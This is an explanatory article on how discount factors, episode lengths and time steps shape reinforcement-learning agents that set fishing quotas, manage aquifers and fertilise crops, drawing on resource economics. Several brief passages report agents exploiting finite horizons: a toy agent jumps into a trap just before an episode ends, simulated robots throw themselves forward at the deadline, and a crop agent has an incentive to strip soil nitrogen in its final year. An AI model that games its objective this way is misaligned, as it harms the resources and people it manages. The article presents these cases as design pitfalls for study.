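# Choosing discount rates and planning horizons for AI agents that manage natural resources

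## What is an agent's time preference?

Time preference is the weight a decision-maker gives to a benefit now compared with the same benefit later. Economists have long used the idea to describe people, firms and governments, but it also applies to software. A program that sets catch limits for a fishing fleet, nitrogen doses for a field or water releases from a dam has to trade this year's yield against later yields. Its designers determine how much weight later yields get, sometimes deliberately and sometimes by leaving a setting at its default.

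Many of these programs use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which decisions earn the most reward. *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) lists proposals for setting fishing quotas, choosing protected areas, patrolling against poachers and fertilising crops. Most such uses were still only proposals in 2022.

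### An agent that sets a fishing quota

Suppose a regulator sets one quota a year for one fish stock. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) trained a program to do this job. The program is the agent, and everything it deals with, here a simulated fish population, is the environment. Each year the agent receives the state (the amount of fish in the water) and takes an action (the quota). The fleet lands its catch, the remaining fish breed, and the simulation returns a new state and a reward, a number that scores the year. Here the reward is the harvest.

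A policy is the rule that links states to actions. Here, it gives a quota for every possible stock size. An episode is one simulated run from start to end. During training, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise the total reward, over many episodes of many steps each.

Mathematicians had already solved this simple version of the problem, so Lapeyrolerie and colleagues could compare their agent's policy with the best one. The best policy is to leave a fixed amount of fish in the water after the harvest (the escapement), take everything above it, and stop fishing whenever the stock is below it. The agent started with no knowledge of the growth equation and learned nearly the same rule. Over 100 simulated runs, its total reward was indistinguishable from the optimum, though it left slightly more fish in the sea. The researchers then applied the policy to stock records for Argentine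 hake from 1986 to 2014, when the stock fell markedly and fleets cut their catch only slowly. The agent's quotas were lower than the real catch in every year, and it would have closed the fishery as the decline went on, though nobody can say whether the hake would then have recovered.

Closing a fishery gives up a guaranteed reward this year for larger rewards later. An agent will learn to make this trade only if its training objective gives enough weight to later rewards.

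### The discounted sum

The usual objective, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, is the discounted sum of rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the reward from the coming step, R₂ the reward from the one after, and so on. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the reward lies in the future. With γ = 0.95, a catch of 100 tonnes adds about 60 tonnes to the sum if it is ten steps in the future and about 8 tonnes if it is fifty.

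An agent with γ = 0 counts only the reward from the coming step. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, simulated such an agent managing a fishery. The stock began at 10 units, the most its habitat could support, and the largest harvest it could sustain was 1 unit per period. The agent maximised each period's profit and ignored the stock, so it harvested at the permitted cap of 1.5 units. At first it earned more than the optimal policy, which used γ = 0.95, but the stock was gone within about 15 periods. For the rest of the 500 periods, the agent harvested whatever random regrowth appeared and earned about a sixth of the optimal policy's profit.

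For γ between 0 and 1, *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) gives the rule of thumb that an agent's horizon is about 1/(1−γ) steps. This effective horizon is 20 steps for γ = 0.95 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The rule can be derived by adding up a steady catch that continues forever. At 100 tonnes a step and γ = 0.95, the discounted total is 2,000 tonnes, the same as 20 steps' catch with no discounting.

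Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry some weight, though. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and 37% of the total weight falls after that point. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight. This equals log ε / log γ, rounded up. For γ = 0.99, covering 95% of the weight takes 299 steps and covering 99% takes 459.

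Some investments in nature pay off very late on this scale. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also trained an agent to protect an ecosystem that was drifting towards a tipping point, with one decision a year. The agent spent heavily early on, and its results fell well below those of a simpler fixed policy before overtaking them around the 200th step. With γ = 0.95, a reward 200 steps away is weighted at about 0.00004, so a benefit that distant could hardly justify any spending now.

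### The end of the episode

Episode length can also cut off the future abruptly. If an episode ends after 30 yearly steps and the agent gets no credit for what happens later, year 31 has zero weight whatever the value of γ.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) illustrated the effect with a toy problem in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump into a trap, which earns a reward of 1 but brings a penalty of 1 at every later step. If its input includes the time remaining, the agent learns to wait until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before any penalty arrives.

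In *Playing games against nature*, Ermon, Conrad and colleagues (2012) computed quotas for Pacific halibut in part of the Gulf of Alaska, using yearly steps, a 33-year horizon and a 5% discount rate. They used exact optimisation rather than a learning agent, but the objective has the same form. The resulting plan calls for a very large harvest in the final year, because the objective gives no reason to leave fish that are profitable to catch. Ermon and colleagues call this an artefact of the finite horizon. The final harvest contributed less than 8% of the plan's discounted revenue, but it would affect the halibut population much more than that share suggests.

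They also tried a rolling horizon, which means planning 33 years ahead, carrying out only the first year, and then planning 33 years ahead again from the new stock. The plan never reaches its last year, so the stock is no longer plundered at the end. Discounted revenue over the 33 years fell by about 3.5%, but part of that loss is the value of the fish left at the end.

Pardo and colleagues offer another remedy, for tasks that go on indefinitely and have time limits only because short runs make training more varied. When an episode reaches its time limit, the algorithm credits the last state with an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. For a natural resource, this amounts to assigning an end value to whatever stock remains. In one test, a simulated one-legged robot trained this way in 200-step episodes later hopped for at least a million steps. Robots trained to maximize reward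 before a fixed deadline learned to throw themselves forward at the end and fall over.

How far ahead an agent's objective extends depends on the step length and episode length as well as the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, yearly steps and 30-year episodes, a catch in year 30 keeps about three quarters of its value, but a catch in year 31 counts for nothing because the episode has ended. With daily steps, the same γ gives catches almost no weight long before the episode ends.

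### From steps to years

That last comparison needs a conversion, because γ applies per step and the people who govern a fishery think in years. Economists work with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future value. At a rate of ρ, a benefit one year away has a weight of 1/(1+ρ). The 5% in the halibut model therefore corresponds to a yearly factor of 0.952. An agent that takes n steps a year gives the same benefit a weight of γ multiplied by itself n times, or γⁿ. Setting the two equal gives

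ρ = γ^(−n) − 1

When the agent takes one step a year, this rate reduces to (1−γ)/γ. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes this expression as the interest rate implied by a discount factor.

A natural value to try in the formula is 0.99, which is the default for the common training method PPO in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows the result at four step lengths.

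| Step length | Steps a year (n) | Yearly discount rate | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward ten years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 | 1.0% | 100 years | 0.90 |
| Month | 12 | 12.8% | 8.3 years | 0.30 |
| Week | 52 | 69% | 1.9 years | 0.005 |
| Day | 365 | about 3,800% | 100 days | about 10⁻¹⁶ |

Depending on the length of the time step, the same γ can make an agent more patient than most governments or so indifferent to next year that no fishery could survive if the agent acted on it fully. To discount at 2% a year, an agent with yearly steps needs γ = 0.98, and an agent with daily steps needs about 0.99995. Small rounding differences matter when γ is this close to 1. With daily steps, 0.9999 gives a discount rate of 3.7% a year and 0.999 gives 44%.

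Engineers already know this problem from machines that act much faster. Tallec and colleagues point out that if γ stays fixed while the time steps get shorter, the agent becomes more short-sighted in real time. They fix this by raising γ to the power of the step length, which keeps the horizon constant in seconds (or years). The designer of a quota-setting agent could do the same.

Very short steps can cause problems even when γ is right. One day's quota barely changes the long-run total, so good and bad actions are hard to distinguish with an algorithm that ranks them by estimated value. Tallec and colleagues proved that the difference in value between actions shrinks in proportion to the step, and found that standard methods of this type fail when steps become very small, even with γ properly rescaled.

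### Slow resources

Ermon and colleagues describe a renewable resource as one whose stock is constantly replenished by growth. Such a resource is slow when its replenishment, such as the recharge of an aquifer or the recovery of damaged soil, takes years to centuries. Their halibut model provides an example near the lower end of that range. With its fitted growth rates, no fishing and no bad years, a stock at a tenth of the habitat's capacity would take about ten years to get back to half. The right-hand column of the table shows how much that recovery is worth to an agent with γ = 0.99. With yearly steps it keeps nine tenths of its value, but with daily steps it is worth so little that the agent has almost no reason to wait for it.

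Fisheries, farming, water and energy storage all involve slow processes. A crop grows in a season, while the soil under it gains or loses fertility over decades. A reservoir can refill in one wet winter, but some aquifers take centuries. A battery charges in hours but wears irreversibly over years. In each case, decisions are made over much shorter periods than their consequences take to develop, and designers tend to match the agent's time step to the decisions.

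### What the discount factor stands for

People set γ below 1 for quite different reasons, and the number looks the same whichever they had in mind.

An agent's time preference may express a judgement about value. Pure time preference is the part of a discount rate that values a benefit less only because it comes later. Rawat notes that economists treat the discount factor as a basic fact about someone's preferences, to measure or argue over. For a public fishery it is also an ethical matter, since different people may eat the later catch. On this reading, using γ = 0.99 with daily steps means valuing a tonne of fish a year from now the same as 26 kilograms today.

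The discount factor γ may instead stand for the chance that the process continues at each step. If the process has a probability of 1−γ of ending at each step, its expected undiscounted total reward equals the discounted sum of the rewards it would earn if it never ended. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) uses this equivalence to interpret discounting as a way to make a policy robust to the risk of ending. Under this interpretation, γ = 0.99 with daily steps means a 97% chance that a fishery shuts down for good within a year.

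Dewanto and Gallagher observe that γ is the same in every state and after every action, so it can misrepresent an ending that depends on what the agent does. A constant γ might represent the risk of a fishing ban or a disease from elsewhere reasonably well, but not the risk of collapse from overfishing, because the quota helps to cause that collapse. If a designer lowers γ to allow for the risk of collapse, the agent will tend to take more fish now, which makes collapse more likely. That risk belongs in the simulation, where a smaller quota can reduce it.

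Or γ may be a convenience for the learning algorithm. It keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and helps the calculation settle on an answer. Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting because γ is part of the solution method and doesn't describe anything in the environment. Rawat likewise finds that γ is often a tuning parameter in reinforcement learning and isn't meant to represent anyone's preferences. Even when γ is chosen for convenience, the trained policy is still short-sighted.

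A single discount factor can also combine several of these reasons. A pure time preference that takes 1% off each year, together with a 1% yearly chance that the fishery ends for outside reasons, gives a yearly factor of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, or a discount rate of 2.0%. A reader who sees only 0.9801 cannot recover the two parts, or tell whether an engineer chose the figure because training went smoothly with it. Each reason has to be checked differently. Pure time preference is a value judgement, so the check is whether the person who made it was entitled to. The hazard rate has to be checked against data, and a figure chosen for convenience in training can be tested by raising γ and seeing whether the quotas change.

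## How does a discount rate deplete or preserve a stock?

Raising γ would change the best quota a great deal for some stocks and hardly at all for others, mainly because some grow much faster than others. Economists worked this out long ago by treating the fish left in the sea as capital. Anthony Scott, a pioneer of resource economics, wrote in 1954 that conserving a natural resource is an investment, just as adding to a supply of machines is (quoted in Munro and Sumaila, *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, 2015). On this view, the discount rate is the minimum return a stock must earn, and a manager who applies it sells off any stock that earns less.

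### The return on a fish left in the water

The standard model of a fish population is logistic growth. If a manager leaves E tonnes in the water after the harvest, the stock grows over the next year by

growth = rE(1 − E/K)

K is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the habitat can support. The intrinsic growth rate, r, is the yearly rate at which a very small population grows when it has plenty of food and space. A small stock adds few tonnes because it has few breeders, and a stock near K adds few because it is crowded. Growth peaks at rK/4 when the stock is half of K. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest the stock can support every year without declining.

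Suppose the manager is deciding whether to leave one more tonne. Landing it yields a tonne today. Leaving it yields that tonne next year plus the extra growth it causes, which is the slope of the growth curve, r(1 − 2E/K). A tonne next year is worth 1/(1+ρ) today, so leaving it pays as long as the slope is greater than the discount rate ρ. The manager should stop where the two are equal:

r(1 − 2E/K) = ρ, which gives E* = (K/2)(1 − ρ/r)

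The best escapement, E* (the stock left after harvest), depends on the discount rate ρ only through the ratio ρ/r, where r is the stock's intrinsic growth rate. When ρ is at least r, the manager harvests the whole stock. This result assumes a fixed price and no fishing costs.

Two stocks each have a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes. The faster-growing one has a growth rate (r) of 0.4 and a maximum sustainable yield of 100 tonnes a year. At a discount rate of 2%, the rule leaves 475 tonnes in the water, and at 7% it leaves 412. The yearly catch is still about 97 tonnes at 7%, so the higher discount rate reduces it only slightly.

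The slow stock has r = 0.05 and a maximum sustainable yield of 12.5 tonnes a year. At a discount rate of 2%, the rule leaves 300 tonnes, and at 5% or more it leaves none. At 7%, catching 12.5 tonnes a year forever is worth about 179 tonnes today, but the manager could immediately catch the 500 tonnes that produce that yield. At 69%, the annual rate that γ = 0.99 implies with weekly steps, the rule empties both stocks.

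An agent with yearly steps will leave some fish uncaught only if γ exceeds 1/(1+r). This threshold is 0.71 for the fast stock and 0.952 for the slow one, so an agent with γ = 0.95 would conserve the fast stock and fish out the slow one.

Mendelssohn (1982), in *Discount Factors and Risk Aversion in Managing Random Fish Populations*, found that the discount rate can have little effect on the best policy when a stock grows very fast. In the paper's model of salmon runs in Bristol Bay, Alaska, a small run produces more than four recruits per spawner. Mendelssohn computed the best policy for discount factors from 0.99 to 0.70, or rates from 1% to 43%. The policies for the lowest and highest rates left the same number of spawners at 50 of the 100 run sizes on the model's grid and differed by one grid point at the others.

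Applying the slope rule to the same growth curve gives a somewhat larger effect. The best number of spawners falls from about 745,000 at a 1% discount rate to about 610,000 at 43%, and the average catch falls by about 3%. The estimated value of the fishery is much more sensitive to the rate. Mendelssohn concluded that a manager setting harvests need not worry much about the exact discount factor, but that it matters when deciding whether to invest in improving a salmon stream.

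### When extinction maximises profit

Colin Clark, a Canadian mathematician, showed in two 1973 papers that an owner maximising profit might deliberately fish a stock to extinction. Some early fisheries economists had thought private ownership would rule out overfishing. As Munro and Sumaila recount, a 1962 study of Pacific halibut by Crutchfield and Zellner concluded that a sole owner would never push a stock below the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield, however high the owner's discount rate. Clark disputed that conclusion in 1971.

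Fishing a stock to extinction maximizes discounted profit only if catching the last fish is still profitable and the discount rate (ρ) is high compared with the stock's growth rate (r). Munro and Sumaila first give the second condition as ρ > r, for a fishery where the cost of catching a tonne doesn't depend on how many fish remain. They add that Clark's more rigorous condition was ρ > 2r.

The factor of two accounts for the cost of fishing. When fish cost more to catch as they become scarce, a fish left in the water earns a return both by adding to growth and by making later catches cheaper. The return from growth cannot exceed r. If catching the last fish would still be profitable, and costs rise at an increasing rate as the stock shrinks, the cost saving can add at most another r. Under these conditions, a discount rate above 2r exceeds the total return at every stock size. Between r and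 2r, the outcome depends on the costs. That range is 5% to 10% for the slow stock and 40% to 80% for the fast stock.

The initial size of the stock can also matter. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* finds that when the benefit from a harvest doesn't rise in proportion to the harvest's size, a discount rate above the stock's growth potential makes extinction optimal only if the initial stock is small.

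Clark's argument applies to a public manager as well as a private owner, since both make the same calculation. Munro and Sumaila give two reasons to expect a better result from the public manager. Society's discount rate is probably lower than a private firm's, and a public manager can count existence value, which is the value people place on a species existing. They note that existence value can restrain the harvest even when fishing costs don't rise as the stock shrinks. An AI agent rewarded only for its catch ignores existence value, as a private owner would, even if it works for a public manager.

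### Random growth and closed seasons

The growth of real stocks varies randomly. In 1979 William Reed extended the rule to random growth and showed that constant escapement, which Lapeyrolerie and colleagues used as their benchmark, is still the best policy.

The best number of fish to leave is the same every year because next year's stock depends only on that number and on chance, not on how large the stock was before the harvest. The catch rises and falls with the stock. If random shocks multiply next year's stock by a factor that averages one, and the stock recovers to at least E* even in bad years, the formula above still gives the best escapement.

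Constant escapement can make a fleet's income very uneven. Mendelssohn found that when large landings depress the price, or the manager dislikes risk, the best policy is to take more fish than constant escapement would at low stocks and fewer at high ones, which smooths the catch. Ermon and colleagues found that a fixed cost for every year with any fishing makes the best catch more uneven. The manager keeps the fishery closed until the stock passes an upper threshold, allows fishing until it falls to a lower one, and then closes the fishery again. Their halibut plan follows such a cycle.

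Closing a badly depleted fishery is good policy under fairly general conditions. In *New insights from the canonical fisheries model*, Nævdal and Skonhoft (2018) proved that if the discount rate is below the stock's intrinsic growth rate and the first tonne of catch has a finite value, there is always a range of low stocks at which the best harvest is zero. This holds even if scarce fish are no harder to catch.

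They also proved that the value of one more fish in the water rises without limit as the stock approaches zero, because a slightly larger stock recovers to a fishable size sooner. For the fast stock at a 2% discount rate, their formula implies that halving a tiny population nearly doubles the value of each remaining tonne. An end value that credits every tonne equally would therefore undervalue the last fish most.

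### Harvest costs that rise as fish become scarce

Catching a tonne of fish usually takes more time and fuel when the stock is thin than when it is dense. In 1975 Clark and the economist Gordon Munro added this difference to the rule. In their version, the return on a tonne left in the water is its effect on growth plus the saving it brings on future catches, and the manager leaves fish until that total equals the discount rate.

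Suppose that a day's catch is proportional to the stock, and that fishing either example stock only breaks even when the stock is down to 200 tonnes. The table compares the best escapement with and without fishing costs.

| Yearly discount rate | Fast stock, no costs | Fast stock, with costs | Slow stock, no costs | Slow stock, with costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 475 t | 569 t | 300 t | 481 t |
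| 7% | 412 t | 530 t | none | 326 t |
| 12.8% | 340 t | 489 t | none | 269 t |
| 69% | none | 297 t | none | 212 t |

When fishing costs are included, no discount rate empties either stock, because fishing below 200 tonnes loses money. According to Munro and Sumaila, Scott described in 1955 how an owner who cares only about the current season fishes the stock down towards the point where profit disappears, which is also where a fishery open to everyone ends up. At a 69% discount rate, the slow stock still falls to about a fifth of its carrying capacity, and the yearly catch is about 8 tonnes instead of 12.5.

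*The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks* (Clark, Clarke and Munro, 1979) includes interest and depreciation on boats in the cost of fishing. A higher discount rate makes boats more expensive to own, which favours a larger stock and counteracts the usual effect of impatience. But once an owner has bought boats that have no other use, their purchase price no longer counts as a cost of fishing, so the most profitable stock is smaller until the boats wear out.

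Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, argued that with realistic costs, fishing a stock to extinction is unlikely to be profitable. They studied four fisheries, for two kinds of tuna, tiger prawns and orange roughy (a long-lived, slow-growing fish), and estimated that the most profitable stock in each was larger than the stock that gives the maximum sustainable yield. According to the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), once stocks reached that size, fleets would need 20% to 30% less fishing effort to land the same catch or slightly less.

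*Maximizing profits and conserving stocks in the Australian Northern Prawn Fishery* (Kompas, Dichmont and colleagues, 2010) describes the model used to set fishing effort there for 2008 and 2009. At a 5% discount rate, the most profitable spawning stock was 26% above the maximum-yield level for grooved tiger prawns and 9% above it for brown tiger prawns. The most profitable stock would fall below the maximum-yield level only at discount rates above 100% for grooved tiger prawns and 20% for brown.

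The price of prawns and the cost of fuel had much larger effects than the discount rate. But prawns turn over quickly. Even without fishing, only about a tenth would survive a year at the model's natural death rate, so this result is weak evidence of how a high discount rate affects stocks that turn over slowly. Orange roughy is a better test of the argument.

Clark, Munro and Sumaila replied in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* (2010) that fears of extinction under private ownership still had a basis. Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton answered in a comment that the most profitable stock may be larger than the stock that gives the maximum yield, even when growth is very slow and the discount rate is much higher.

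The disagreement came down to two exponents in the formula for the catch, which Munro and Sumaila set out as

catch = q × effort^α × stock^β

The constant q measures how effective the gear is. The exponent β measures how strongly the catch depends on the number of fish, and α measures how strongly it depends on effort. Clark showed that if α + β is greater than 1, extinction is never optimal at any discount rate. If the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction optimal. Grafton and colleagues' estimates of α and β for one of the fisheries they studied added up to exactly 1.

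At a sum of 1, the cost of catching a tonne depends only on the share of the stock taken. Landing 5% of a nearly extinct stock costs as much per tonne as landing 5% of a full one, so scarcity does not protect the last few animals. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn, 1982) found that an earlier model, in which extinction was optimal for slow-growing species, relied on the same assumption. When Sinn let costs rise without limit as the stock shrank, extinction was no longer optimal in that model.

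Whether harvesting costs rise steeply as a stock shrinks depends on the species. Sinn considers this plausible for fish scattered over the ocean, but less so for fish that gather in dense schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy, whose catches may stay high until the stock is almost gone. A simulator that assumes costs rise with scarcity could therefore understate the risk that an agent with a high discount rate will deplete a schooling species.

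### Aquifers

In the simplest model of an aquifer, rain adds the same amount of water every year, however much is already in the ground. Leaving an extra cubic metre there doesn't increase future recharge, so without pumping costs any positive discount rate would justify using up the store and then living on the yearly recharge.

Water left in an aquifer is worth keeping because pumping costs less when the water table is higher. Suppose an aquifer receives 10 million cubic metres a year and supplies the same amount in the long run. If removing one extra million cubic metres raises the cost of pumping by 0.1 cent per cubic metre, it adds $10,000 to the pumping bill every year after that. At a discount rate of 2%, that future cost is worth $500,000 today, or 50 cents for each extra cubic metre removed. At 7%, it is worth 14 cents per cubic metre. If the aquifer had ten times the area, the same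 removal would lower the water table only a tenth as far, and the two figures would be 5 cents and 1.4 cents.

In *Competition Versus Optimal Control in Groundwater Pumping* (1980), Micha Gisser and David Sánchez compared ideal management of a New Mexico aquifer with unregulated pumping, in which farmers ignore their effect on the future water table. They found that for a large aquifer, the difference in total benefit was too small to matter. If that holds generally, an agent with γ = 0 would manage such an aquifer almost as well as a patient agent would.

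Gisser and Sánchez assumed that demand for water stays constant. *Planning versus competitive rates of groundwater pumping* (Brill and Burness, 1994) found a larger gap between planned and unregulated pumping when demand grows. *Groundwater and ecosystems damages* (Esteban and Albiac, 2011) studied two aquifers in Spain and found that management brings larger gains when the calculation includes damage to ecosystems that depend on the groundwater. An agent rewarded only for crop income minus pumping costs would ignore that damage at any discount rate.

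### Stocks with a tipping point

In the logistic growth model, even a handful of fish can recover, but some real populations shrink once they fall below a critical size, for example because the survivors struggle to find mates. Sinn pointed out that rising harvest costs may then fail to prevent extinction. If fishing is still profitable at the critical size, the fleet can push the population below it, and the remaining fish die out even though catching them would no longer be profitable.

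A tipping point also changes how the stock responds to the discount rate. Take a stock with a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes that declines whenever it is below 200 tonnes:

growth = 0.1 × E × (E/200 − 1) × (1 − E/1,000)

With no fishing costs, the slope rule gives a best escapement of 683 tonnes at a discount rate of 2%, 616 tonnes at 7% and 600 tonnes at 8%. Just above 8%, the best escapement drops to zero, meaning the manager does better by selling all the fish. This is because the stock's highest percentage growth is 8% a year, or 48 tonnes, which it reaches at 600 tonnes.

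The best escapement never lies between zero and 600 tonnes, so a small change in an agent's settings can decide whether the stock survives. With yearly steps and a full stock at the start, an optimal agent would keep about 608 tonnes at γ = 0.93 but fish the stock out at γ = 0.92. A designer who tested only the higher value would see no sign of the collapse.

The best choice also depends on the size of the starting stock. At 7%, a manager does better to keep a healthy stock, because 616 tonnes in the water are worth about 703 tonnes of present catch. If the manager inherits only 250 tonnes, the stock would take about 21 years to recover without fishing, and at 7% the later catches would be worth only about 180 tonnes today. That is less than the 250 tonnes available now, so the manager would do better to land them all. At 2%, recovery would be worth about 1,700 tonnes, so the manager would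 wait.

### Learning about the stock

All these calculations treat the growth curve as known, but managers have to estimate it. An error in r can matter as much as the discount rate. At a discount rate of 4%, the rule leaves 100 tonnes if r is 0.05 and none if r is 0.04.

Managers can sometimes learn more by experimenting, such as by cutting the catch in one area to see how quickly the fish return. Ecologists call this active adaptive management. It gives up some benefit now for information that may improve later decisions, so its value depends on how much weight the manager gives to later outcomes.

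Suppose an experiment reduces this year's catch by 10 tonnes and takes 20 years to give a clear answer, after which better quotas add 1 tonne to every year's catch. At a 2% discount rate, the improvement is worth about 34 tonnes today, far more than the catch given up. At 5%, it is worth about 7.5 tonnes, less than the catch given up. At 12.8%, the rate that γ = 0.99 implies with monthly steps, it is worth less than 1 tonne. Managers usually wait longer for an answer when a stock changes slowly, so high discount rates discourage research most for the stocks where mistakes take longest to repair.

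*How we value the future affects our desire to learn* (Moore, Hauser and McCarthy, 2008) models a harvested population whose manager doesn't know how quickly it would recover after becoming too small to harvest. With a constant discount rate of 5% a year, managing the population to learn this brought little benefit.

Other forms of discounting that gave the distant future more weight led to more cautious harvests but didn't necessarily encourage experiments. This may be because a manager learns most about how a stock recovers from very low levels when it is at those levels, and a patient manager avoids letting it fall that far. The best policies under these forms of discounting also differed from those produced by lowering the constant rate, so no single value of γ could reproduce them.

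If the simulator uses the same growth rate in every training run, the trained agent has nothing to learn about that rate, and experimenting has no value even at γ = 0.999. A longer horizon could make experimenting worthwhile only if the growth rate varied between runs and the agent had some record of past catches and stock sizes from which to infer it.

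## How far ahead do farm and fishery controllers look?

How far ahead an agent needs to look depends on how fast the stock grows. It is harder to find out how far ahead existing agents look, because many papers name the training algorithm but not the discount factor γ, and few test more than one value. The farm agents mostly act every week or two and train on a few seasons, while the fishery agents act once a year and often train on decades or centuries.

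### Five years of maize

On a farm with annual crops, the soil is the resource that changes slowly. Maize takes up nitrogen, while fertiliser, decaying plant matter and crops such as soybeans put it back. The first farm simulators for reinforcement learning covered a single growing season, so the state of the soil after harvest had no effect on the reward. *Learning Long-Term Crop Management Strategies with CyclesGym* (Turchetta, Corinzia and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first such simulator that ran for several years.

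CyclesGym is built around Cycles, a program that simulates water, carbon, nitrogen and plant growth day by day. In the main experiment, an agent grows maize at Rock Springs, Pennsylvania. Each week it receives data on the weather, crop and soil, then applies between 0 and 150 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. The reward is the value of the harvest minus the cost of the nitrogen.

Turchetta and colleagues trained separate agents on episodes of one, two and five years. They also ran the one-year agent on episodes longer than a year. The table gives average profit in thousands of dollars per hectare per year.

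| Policy | Run for 1 year | Run for 2 years | Run for 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on episodes of that length | 2.05 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Agent trained on one-year episodes | 2.05 | 1.93 | 1.74 |
| Fixed schedule supplied with Cycles | 1.87 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| No fertiliser | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Over five years, the one-year agent earned 14% less than the five-year agent. One explanation is that it ran down the soil because nothing after the first harvest had counted in its training.

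The bottom two rows suggest another explanation. Without fertiliser, profit drops from $740 in the first year to an average of about $290 over the next four, so the simulated field must start with a supply of nitrogen that later crops don't get. The fixed schedule applies the same doses every year, and its average profit was $310 lower over five years than over one. The one-year agent's average fell by the same amount. It had trained only on fresh soil, so it may have learned to fertilise in a way that doesn't suit soil that has already grown a crop. Training an agent on one-year episodes that start from soils with different histories would separate the two explanations. If that agent still fell behind over five years, the short horizon would be the likely cause.

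The five-year agent had an incentive to deplete the soil's nitrogen in year five, because its reward did not count nitrogen left in the soil after the last harvest. Its inputs included the number of years left, so it could tell when the final year had come.

The reward also leaves out nitrate leaching, greenhouse gases and the cost of each trip across the field. The agents typically applied much more nitrogen than the fixed schedules, often in small, frequent doses. Their lead over expert advice reached almost 30% over five years. Turchetta and colleagues think the reward's omissions probably explain much of that lead, because the experts take environmental rules into account. In a one-year version that charged $50 per hectare for every application, the agents fertilised less often.

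### One default, two discount rates

In CyclesGym's second task, an agent chooses each spring between maize and soybeans and picks a planting week. Nobody applies fertiliser, so the maize depends on nitrogen already in the soil, some of it left by earlier soybeans. An episode uses the weather from 1980 to 1998, with one decision a year.

Turchetta and colleagues trained the agents for both tasks with PPO from Stable-Baselines3. They changed how often the crop-choice policy updated but otherwise kept the library's defaults, which include a discount factor of γ = 0.99. This equals a discount rate of about 69% a year for weekly fertiliser decisions and 1% for yearly crop choices. A benefit five years away keeps 7% of its value in the fertiliser task and 95% in the crop-choice task. On a farm that used both agents, the crop planner would give that benefit 13 times as much weight as the fertiliser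 agent would.

A 69% discount rate did no visible harm to the fertiliser agent, whose average profit over five years was almost as high as the one-year agent's on fresh soil. One reason is that nitrogen raises the harvest in the same season. At γ = 0.99 a week, a harvest 15 weeks after fertilising keeps 86% of its value, which affects the agent about as much as a 16% rise in the price of fertiliser. Farmers who leave the soil short of nitrogen this year can also buy more next year, whereas a fishing fleet can't buy replacements for the spawning fish it has caught.

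Harm to the parts of the soil that change slowly would be hard to see in five years. Suppose a practice that builds up organic matter costs $50 per hectare now and adds $5 to the value of every later year's crop. It pays for itself in ten years. The added value is worth about $495 today at the crop planner's 1% discount rate, but only $7 at the fertiliser agent's 69%. Over a five-year episode, the practice would lose money even with no discounting, because only four later crops would count, adding $20.

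The experiments also didn't include an agent with a higher γ, so they couldn't have shown whether the default γ made performance worse. A direct test would be to retrain the fertiliser agent on longer episodes with γ = 0.9998, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 1% a year with weekly steps.

The low discount rate in the crop-choice task didn't guarantee good results either. The agents planted mostly soybeans and occasionally maize, because maize after maize yields poorly without fertiliser. In training they averaged $1,350 per hectare per year, compared with $1,300 for planting soybeans every year. But when the researchers moved the agents to a second site for 36 years, they averaged $1,130, ranging from $740 to $1,250 across five training runs. A fixed rotation of two soybean years and one maize year earned $1,190 there.

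Missing information seems to have limited the agents more than short planning horizons did. In training and in two of the three tests, agents that received only a list of past crops did better than agents that received soil nitrogen readings. Turchetta and colleagues suspect that the crop history reflects plant residues that the nitrogen readings don't capture.

### Single seasons and orchards

Some simulators, such as CropGym for winter wheat and gym-DSSAT for maize, cover one season. That is long enough for an agent to learn when to fertilise a crop, but its reward doesn't depend on the condition of the field the following spring.

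Fruit trees make this limit more serious, since one season's care affects later crops from the same tree. *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) describes a simulator with 23 annual crops and two perennial ones, pears and jujubes (Chinese dates). The simulated trees keep their roots and stems through the winter and grow more slowly as they age. By default, each time step is one day and the reward depends on yield, but users can lengthen the step and add penalties, for example for fertiliser costs or runoff.

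Agents trained on one season of wheat clearly outperformed a fixed schedule that alternated nitrogen and water every two weeks. Agents trained on three seasons of jujube, with a decision every two weeks, did worse than a simple schedule of monthly nitrogen and water. Solow and colleagues conclude that standard algorithms struggle with long horizons and delayed feedback. Training an agent on long episodes therefore doesn't ensure that it can plan that far ahead.

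The paper doesn't report γ for these experiments, but an example command in its appendix trains a wheat agent with γ = 0.95. With the default daily step, this gives an effective horizon of 20 days, and a harvest 100 days away is discounted to 0.6% of its value. An agent with these settings would have almost no incentive to pay for fertiliser in spring unless it were also rewarded for growth before harvest.

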